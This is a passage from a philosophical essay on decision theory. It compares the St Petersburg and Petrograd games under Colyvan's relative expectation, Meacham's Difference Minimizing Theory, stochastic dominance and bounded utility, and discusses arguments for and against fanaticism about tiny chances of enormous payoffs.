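U(x, y; z) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z))

Where these utilities are infinite or undefined, we can find the ratio by using a lottery. Suppose Petrograd+ pays 2 units more than the St Petersburg game on every toss. A player who is indifferent between the Petrograd game and an even chance of Petrograd+ or the St Petersburg game gives the Petrograd game a relative utility of 1/2. The same method easily measures the bonus in the Leningrad games. Measured against a St Petersburg ticket, with nothing as the base, a quarter chance of the bonus has a relative utility of 1/4, and an eighth chance has 1/8.

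Meacham points out that Bartha's theory gives no recommendation without substantive assumptions about the player's preferences, so it can't tell a player who is unsure about separate coins what to prefer. The Encyclopedia adds that two lotteries can have the same relative utility even though one is strictly better. For instance, if the Petrograd game is the measuring stick and getting nothing is the base, both games have a relative utility of 1, because any chance of the Petrograd game short of certainty is worse than a sure St Petersburg ticket.

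### Lining up the payoffs

Meacham's own proposal, Difference Minimizing Theory, lays out each game's payoffs from lowest to highest along a line from 0 to 1, with lengths equal to their probabilities, as Ord's remedy does. Let A(x) and B(x) be the two games' payoffs at point x. The value of A over B is the area between them:

∫₀¹ (A(x) − B(x)) dx

The Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St Petersburg game at every point on the line, so the area is 1. The layout depends only on the payoffs and their probabilities, so the result is the same whether or not the games share a coin. On separate coins, Colyvan's rule pairs every large payoff of one game with small payoffs of the other, which produces the infinite gains and losses. Pairing low payoffs with low ones and high with high minimizes the total size of the differences.

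The method also handles the other cases. The friend's big bet beats the small one by 2/3, as in the standard theory, and the Petrograd game on the altered wheel is ahead by 0.998. Leningrad pays 10 and Leningradskij pays 8 on one stretch of length 1/16, which puts Leningradskij behind by 1/8. Further along the line, Leningradskij gains about 1/8 each time the payoffs double, and they double infinitely often, so its lead is infinite. For games whose areas are infinite on both sides, Meacham adds principal values, but the Petrograd ranking doesn't need them.

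Stochastic equivalence and dominance also give the ranking when the games use separate coins. By stochastic equivalence, options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally choiceworthy, so the Petrograd game is exactly as good on the red coin as on the blue coin. When both games use the blue coin, the Petrograd game is better by dominance, so it is also better when it uses the red coin and the St. Petersburg game uses the blue. Difference Minimizing Theory entails stochastic equivalence, and the argument for ignoring the coin fails without that principle.

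### Two St Petersburg tickets that average to the Petrograd game

In 2009 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that stochastic equivalence conflicts with other attractive principles. Their Example 3.1, which Meacham simplifies, uses an ordinary St Petersburg game, W, and a second fair coin. The game X₁ pays double what W pays if the second coin lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails. The game X₂ pays 2 on heads and double what W pays on tails.

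| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W pays | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2^n |
| X₁ pays if the second coin lands heads | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 2^(n+1) |
| X₁ pays if it lands tails | 2 | 2 | 2 | … | 2 |
| X₂ pays if it lands heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | … | 2 |
| X₂ pays if it lands tails | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 2^(n+1) |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | … | 2^n + 1 |

X₁ and X₂ each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, just as W does. But X₁ + X₂ − 2W = 2 in every state, so the average of X₁ and X₂ is W + 1, which is the Petrograd game.

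Someone who holds two tickets for W could exchange one for X₁ and the other for X₂. Each exchange replaces a ticket with an equally good one, by stochastic equivalence. Yet after both exchanges she is certain to be 2 units richer.

The formal argument, in Meacham's version, combines stochastic equivalence with three premises about a rational person's preferences:

- Her preferences are transitive, and so is her lack of preference. If she has no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, then she has none between A and C.
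- If she has no preference between two games, she has none between nothing and a gamble that pays the difference between them.
- If one game pays at least some fixed amount more than another in every state, she prefers it.

Stochastic equivalence makes her indifferent between X₁ and W, and between W and X₂. She is therefore indifferent between nothing and X₁ − W, and between nothing and W − X₂. Since indifference is transitive, she is also indifferent between X₁ − W and W − X₂, and so between nothing and their difference. But that difference is X₁ + X₂ − 2W, a sure gain of 2 units, which she must prefer to nothing. The contradiction comes from the premise that ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game on a shared coin.

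### Which principle should go?

Vallentyne and Lauwers give up stochastic equivalence, and stochastic dominance with it. Meacham keeps both and denies that lack of preference is transitive. Colyvan and Hájek treat the theorem as a reason for caution about such principles without taking a side. The two theories assign these relative values:

| Comparison | Vallentyne and Lauwers | Meacham |
|---|---|---|
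| Petrograd over St Petersburg, shared coin | 1 | 1 |
| Petrograd over St Petersburg, separate coins | none | 1 |
| X₁ over W | none | 0 |
| St Petersburg over double or nothing on its own payoff | none | 1 |

Giving up stochastic equivalence allows relative values to keep adding up. If they do, the values of X₁ over W and of X₂ over W must sum to 2, so they can't both be zero, and Vallentyne and Lauwers no longer have to say that they are. But Petrograd then stops ranking above St Petersburg if a casino uses a second coin identical to the first. Meacham asks what could justify this. If someone cares only about money, the relevant facts seem to be which sums an option might yield and how likely each sum is, and the choice of coin changes neither.

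Meacham blocks the formal argument by distinguishing two ways of having no preference. Two options are on a par if they have the same value, so that adding a unit to one would make it better than the other. In other cases, neither option is better even though their values aren't the same. He puts the choice between X₁ − W and getting nothing in this second group. X₁ − W pays 2^n on heads and 2 − 2^n on tails, with unlimited gains and losses. If we change X₁ to pay 0 on tails instead of 2, the resulting gamble is clearly worse than X₁ − W, but there is still no clear preference between it and getting nothing. So a person can prefer one gamble to another while having no preference between either gamble and getting nothing.

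This is a good reason to doubt the premise, but it doesn't remove the puzzle about the exchanged tickets. On Meacham's theory, X₁ and X₂ are each on a par with W, but the pair is better than two tickets for W. So he has to deny that replacing each part of a holding with something equally good leaves the whole equally good.

He similarly accepts that the average of two games can be better than either of them. This result doesn't depend on the careful construction of X₁ and X₂. *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* (2006) examines players who share the winnings of independent St Petersburg games.

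If two players split their winnings equally, each gains what *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* calls an added value. It equals the entropy of the split, which is 1 unit here. Each player's share even stochastically dominates a single ticket. For example, the chance of getting more than 2 units rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In games with finite expected values, sharing reduces the risk but leaves the expected value unchanged.

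Meacham's theory also has an awkward consequence for bets on a game's own payoff. Suppose a St Petersburg player may stake whatever she wins on a fair toss for double or nothing. Taking the bet gives her nothing with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. This is the St Petersburg game with its lowest payoff cut from 2 to 0, so committing to the bet in advance violates stochastic dominance, even though the bet is fair whatever she wins. An even stranger case is X₁, which replaces W's payoff with an even chance of double that amount or 2 units. Whatever W pays, this chance is worth one unit more than keeping the payoff, but X₁ is no better than W because the two are stochastically equivalent.

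Meacham replies that replacing a payoff with an even chance of double or nothing preserves a game's value only if one does it finitely many times. Without a limit, one could replace a sure unit with an even chance of 2 or nothing, then replace the 2 with an even chance of 4 or nothing, and so on forever, leaving no chance of winning anything. Everyone has to deny that this preserves value. But this example replaces the same payoff repeatedly, while the St Petersburg player's bet replaces each possible payoff only once. Someone who thinks the bet is fair can allow one replacement for each payoff, however many payoffs there are, and still reject the endless doubling.

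## What do these games show about tiny chances of enormous payoffs?

Colyvan's rule weighs every payoff in proportion to its probability. Suppose a player can choose between a certain 1,000 units and a one-in-a-billion chance of V units. The relative expectation of the gamble over the sure thing is V/10^9 − 1,000, which is positive whenever V is more than 10^12. In general, a chance p of V beats a sure g whenever V exceeds g/p. The rule therefore implies fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. The standard theory implies it too, because the two agree whenever expected values are finite.

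Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of making a vast number of happy lives possible. If that number is large enough, funding the physics has the higher expected value even when the chance of success is one in 10^100. Many people find it absurd to choose the physics on these grounds. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

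### From long shots to St Petersburg games

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, explains why a fanatic must also accept games like St Petersburg. If the first prize is 2 units, a fanatic can find a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it beats 2 units for certain, then a third so large that a 1/8 chance of it beats the second for certain, and so on. For someone who goes by expected value, the prizes could be 2, 9, 73, 1,169 and so on. Suppose a game pays the nth prize if the first heads comes on toss n. This game is better than a sure 9 units, because it offers a 1/8 chance of 73, which is already better, plus chances of other prizes. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the game is better than anything it can pay. Adding one unit to each prize makes a better game, and the fanatic needs a way to compare the two.

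Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers such a game is lying about the size of the bank. Hájek and Smithson answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the offer still has infinite expected value if the player gives it any chance at all of being genuine. Under Colyvan's rule, the prizes don't affect a choice between two options that leave the player with the same chance of the same prizes, because they cancel in every state. But if one option raises that chance even slightly, its relative expectation is infinite and it outweighs any finite benefit from the other.

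### A ticket with no fair price

Russell and Isaacs argue that something is wrong with preferences like these, but that infinite value is not the problem. A St Petersburg ticket is worth more than every finite payoff. Suppose some other outcome, such as true love, is also worth more than every finite payoff. Then it is better than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite amount. So no outcome is worth exactly as much as the ticket.

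Inventing new outcomes doesn't help, because if a prize had the infinite hyperreal value that Ord gives the St Petersburg game, getting that prize for certain would be better than having the ticket in every state, so the two could not be equally good. Colyvan's rule avoids this difficulty because it doesn't assign a value to the ticket alone. Russell and Isaacs list the rule among the alternatives, along with Easwaran's work on principal values.

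Their main objection concerns new information. Lin, who values every dollar equally, holds a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger across town offers her $100 and ticket B, for the same game on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50, so she expects to end up with an equally good ticket and $50 more. When she arrives, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. A's result is still unknown, so A is worth more than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by trading. She keeps A, as she would have done whatever B's result, and goes home $50 poorer.

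Lin still loses money if she plans ahead. In a variant, the stranger will visit her, tell her what A has won, and then let her pay $100 to exchange A for B. Lin knows that she will pay, whatever A has won. Before the visit, this looks like a bad deal to her, so she spends $50 to avoid it, though she could have met the stranger, refused the exchange, and kept A for free.

Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to any finite or endless list of events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will happen. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also better given at least one event, then B is better overall. For finite lists, this is essentially Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a central part of the standard theory. Russell and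 Isaacs think that the main reasons for accepting it also apply to endless lists, since people who violate either version can choose strategies that are certain to leave them worse off, or pay to avoid information. Some philosophers hold that rationality governs only single moments, so a foolish series of choices need not contain an irrational one. That view would excuse Lin, but it would also excuse people who violate the finite version.

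The story assumes that Lin can rank any two options. Colyvan's rule doesn't rank B plus $50 against A, because the tickets use separate coins, so it doesn't imply that she should make the trip. The rule still violates the principle. If the Petrograd ticket uses a red coin and the St Petersburg ticket a blue one, the rule ranks the St Petersburg ticket higher given any result of the red coin, and the Petrograd ticket higher given any result of the blue coin. The principle would then imply that each ticket is better than the other. No consistent ranking allows this, so anyone who accepts the rule's rankings given each separate result has to reject the principle.

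Russell and Isaacs show that, for someone who satisfies the finite version, the countable version holds exactly when there is no endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the last. One option can still be infinitely better than another. For example, a child can consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, as long as such steps don't continue upwards forever.

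They have doubts about this result. Suppose Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the extra life would be long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they allow a St Petersburg game paid in years, which leads to all of Lin's problems. I think the case against Lin is strong, but not clearly stronger than the case for Methuselah.

### A game both better and worse than nothing

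If losses as well as gains can grow without limit, a weaker principle leads to contradiction. Consider a game whose payoffs triple in size and alternate in sign:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 1 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 | −243 |
| Probability × payoff | 1/2 | −3/4 | 9/8 | −27/16 | 81/32 | −243/64 |

If we group the tosses as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, the totals are −1/4, −9/16, −81/64 and so on, so the game is worse than nothing given any of these groups. If we instead leave toss 1 by itself and pair 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, the totals are 1/2, 3/8, 27/32 and so on, so the game is better than nothing given any of these groups. The game is therefore both better and worse than nothing if a gamble must be better than nothing overall whenever it is better than nothing given every event on a list, and likewise for worse.

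One can avoid the problem by denying that utility is unlimited or by rejecting the principle for endless lists. Colyvan's rule requires the second response, because the running totals swing more and more widely and the rule doesn't rank the game against not playing. Goodsell's symmetry argument also requires the second response. The game pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise repeats with every payoff multiplied by −3, so his argument values it at 1/5.

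Another response is that preferences need not cover such games at all. Perhaps a reasonable person gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, or gives large payoffs such small probabilities that every expected value is finite. But it is hard to see why someone who can think of ever larger possibilities should have to stop at some point, or why a clearly described coin game should be impossible to compare with other options.

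### Bounded utility

Suppose the games pay in dollars and x dollars have a utility of 1 − 1/x, for sums of at least one dollar. More money is always better, but utility never reaches 1. The St Petersburg game then has an expected utility of 2/3, the same as a guaranteed $3. The Petrograd game has an expected utility of about 0.764, the same as a guaranteed $4.25. Any bounded utility function that always increases with money gives both games finite expected utilities and ranks Petrograd higher.

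If utility is bounded, the ranking doesn't depend on whether the games share a coin, because expected utility depends only on the payoffs and their probabilities. The Countable Sure Thing Principle also holds, and it no longer conflicts with stochastic equivalence.

But this leaves out the original Petrograd game, which pays in utility. Ord objects that bounding utility also forces people to change their values in finite cases. With the function above, a sure $2 is always better than a coin flip between $1 and any larger sum, however large. With a function that levels off more slowly, more such gambles would be worth taking, but there would still be some sure sum and some chance of winning for which no prize was large enough to justify the gamble.

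Defenders of a bound can appeal to the continuity axiom of the standard theory. Under this axiom, if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Giving a St Petersburg ticket infinite value violates the axiom, because any chance of the ticket, however small, with $1 otherwise, is then better than a sure $2, while $1 with no chance of the ticket is worse. But as the Encyclopedia points out, someone who values the ticket this highly has a reason to reject the axiom.

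### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1777 Buffon proposed treating any probability of 1/10,000 or less as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores his chance of dying within a day, which is about that size. Under this rule, only the first thirteen tosses of the St Petersburg game count, and they are worth about 13 units, compared with about 14 for the same tosses of the Petrograd game.

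Buffon's method gets the gap right, but it ignores unlikely losses as well as unlikely gains. It would rank the earlier game with the huge loss on toss 100 above St Petersburg, even though that loss outweighs all the game's extra units.

Nicholas Smith defended a more flexible version in 2014. He holds that for every gamble, there is some positive probability threshold below which a rational person may ignore outcomes. He argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so a rule to ignore outcomes of probability zero must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule to ignore outcomes below the threshold would also need a margin of error, which would permit ignoring outcomes with probabilities below twice the threshold, then three times the threshold, and eventually all outcomes.

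The Encyclopedia adds that Smith permits but does not require people to ignore small probabilities, so someone who considers them all can still rationally pay a fortune for a St Petersburg ticket. It also cites Yoaav Isaacs, who showed in 2016 that Smith's principle, combined with a consistency principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

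Under Smith's threshold principle, the threshold can vary from one gamble to another, so the principle doesn't by itself prevent the St Petersburg game from ranking above the better Petrograd game. If a player counts only the first ten tosses of the Petrograd game but the first twenty of the St Petersburg game, the Petrograd game is worth about 11 units and the St Petersburg game about 20.

According to Wilkinson, the version that Smith prefers sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes. This version allows fanaticism because a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize has only two outcomes, so it ignores neither. It also conflicts with dominance. A St Petersburg game that stops after twenty tosses has finitely many outcomes, so it keeps its full value of 20. The unlimited game never pays less than the shortened one, but a player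 who ignores everything after toss 13 of the unlimited game values it at about 13.

### Dominance with an uncertain background

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) proposes stochastic dominance as a general rule of choice. The rule ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg, even when the games use separate coins, without requiring anyone to pay a million units to play either. On its own the rule seems too weak, since it doesn't rank betting above not betting when heads wins 3 units and tails loses 1.

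Tarsney answers that anyone who cares about the total value in the world is unsure how much there is apart from the present choice. This uncertain background amount is added to both options. For any level x, winning the bet lifts the total to x or higher if the background is below x by at most 3 units, and losing drops the total below x if the background is at x or less than 1 unit above it. If the background is spread widely enough, and its tails don't thin out too quickly, it is more likely to fall in the first range than the second for every x, so the bet stochastically dominates not betting.

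A long shot needs a much wider spread of background outcomes to dominate a sure thing. In the choice between 1,000 sure units and a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge prize, the prize can raise the chance of reaching a given level by at most one in a billion, whatever its size. If the background is no more than 1,000 units short of that level, the sure units reach it and the long shot almost always misses it. The long shot can therefore dominate only if the background has no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of falling in any particular stretch of 1,000 units, which requires it to be spread over about a trillion units or more. With less uncertainty than that, a person may take the sure thing.

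Wide enough background uncertainty can also make the Petrogradskij game dominate, despite its slightly lower payoff on toss 100. If the background follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thick tails, this happens once the scale of the curve is a little over 10^15 units. So whether a player must prefer the Petrogradskij game depends on how uncertain she is about matters unrelated to either game.

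Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted because it makes the long shot neither better nor worse than the sure thing. Tarsney later defended this middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). He argues that a general requirement to refuse long shots conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences never run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

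### Arguments for taking the long shot

Nick Beckstead's argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades. The first gives up saving one life for certain in return for a 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion. Each later trade multiplies the chance by 0.999999 again in return for a vastly larger number of lives. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 21 million of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must accept such long shots, sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

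They argue for each trade by considering events elsewhere. In the following example, X and Y are options here, and A describes lives in a distant galaxy that choosing between X and Y cannot affect.

| Probability | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| X + A | 1,000,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Y + A | 100 | 100 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y. If the distant lives make no difference to the ranking, then X + A is better than Y + A, so a 98 per cent chance of 1,000,100 lives is better than a 99 per cent chance of 100. Under the general principle Russell calls Separability, adding the same prospect to two options never changes which is better.

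Russell shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when the total number of lives is all that matters. His proof uses games with the same one-unit gap as Petrograd and St Petersburg, but it also works for those two games. The tickets X₁ and X₂ are each equivalent to a St Petersburg ticket, so a Petrograd ticket is better than either by stochastic dominance. Separability then makes two Petrograd tickets better than X₁ and X₂ together. But X₁ and X₂ together always yield the same total as two Petrograd tickets, so two Petrograd tickets would be better than themselves.

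Restricting Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell asks why distant events should be irrelevant only in those cases.

Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism often have to consult ancient history. If utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is the total number of good lives, an even chance of 1,000 lives or 1 is slightly worse than 2 for certain. But if 100 people also lived good lives in ancient Egypt, the gamble becomes better, although nothing about the choice has changed. Giving near and distant lives separate bounded utilities and adding them up avoids this, but Russell notes that some losses in one place are then too large for any gain elsewhere to make up for.

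Wilkinson's final argument replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which people know much less. Given suitable uncertainty about how much value existed there, a long shot plus that unknown value can stochastically dominate a sure thing plus the same unknown value. But once archaeologists discovered the amount, whatever it was, someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks that known past events don't affect the ranking would deny that the long shot was better. Wilkinson finds it absurd to prefer the long shot now while knowing that any such discovery would remove the preference.

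Russell replies that the principle behind this complaint rules out fanaticism too. According to this principle, which he calls Negative Reflection, if one option isn't better than another whatever the answer to some question, it isn't better overall. Suppose again that Petrograd is played with the red coin and St Petersburg with the blue coin. Given any result of the red coin, the Petrograd ticket has paid a finite sum and isn't better than the unresolved St Petersburg ticket. Negative Reflection then implies that the Petrograd ticket isn't better overall, but stochastic dominance implies that it is. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore reject Negative Reflection, the principle on which Wilkinson relies.

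Vallentyne and Lauwers, who extend Colyvan's rule and reject stochastic dominance, can avoid both contradictions. Colyvan's rule satisfies Separability, because anything added to both options cancels in every state. It also satisfies Negative Reflection, because if the average difference between two options is positive, it must be positive given at least one answer. Supporters of the rule can therefore use the general form of the argument from distant galaxies, but not the argument from the Indus Valley, which relies on stochastic dominance to show that the long shot is better.
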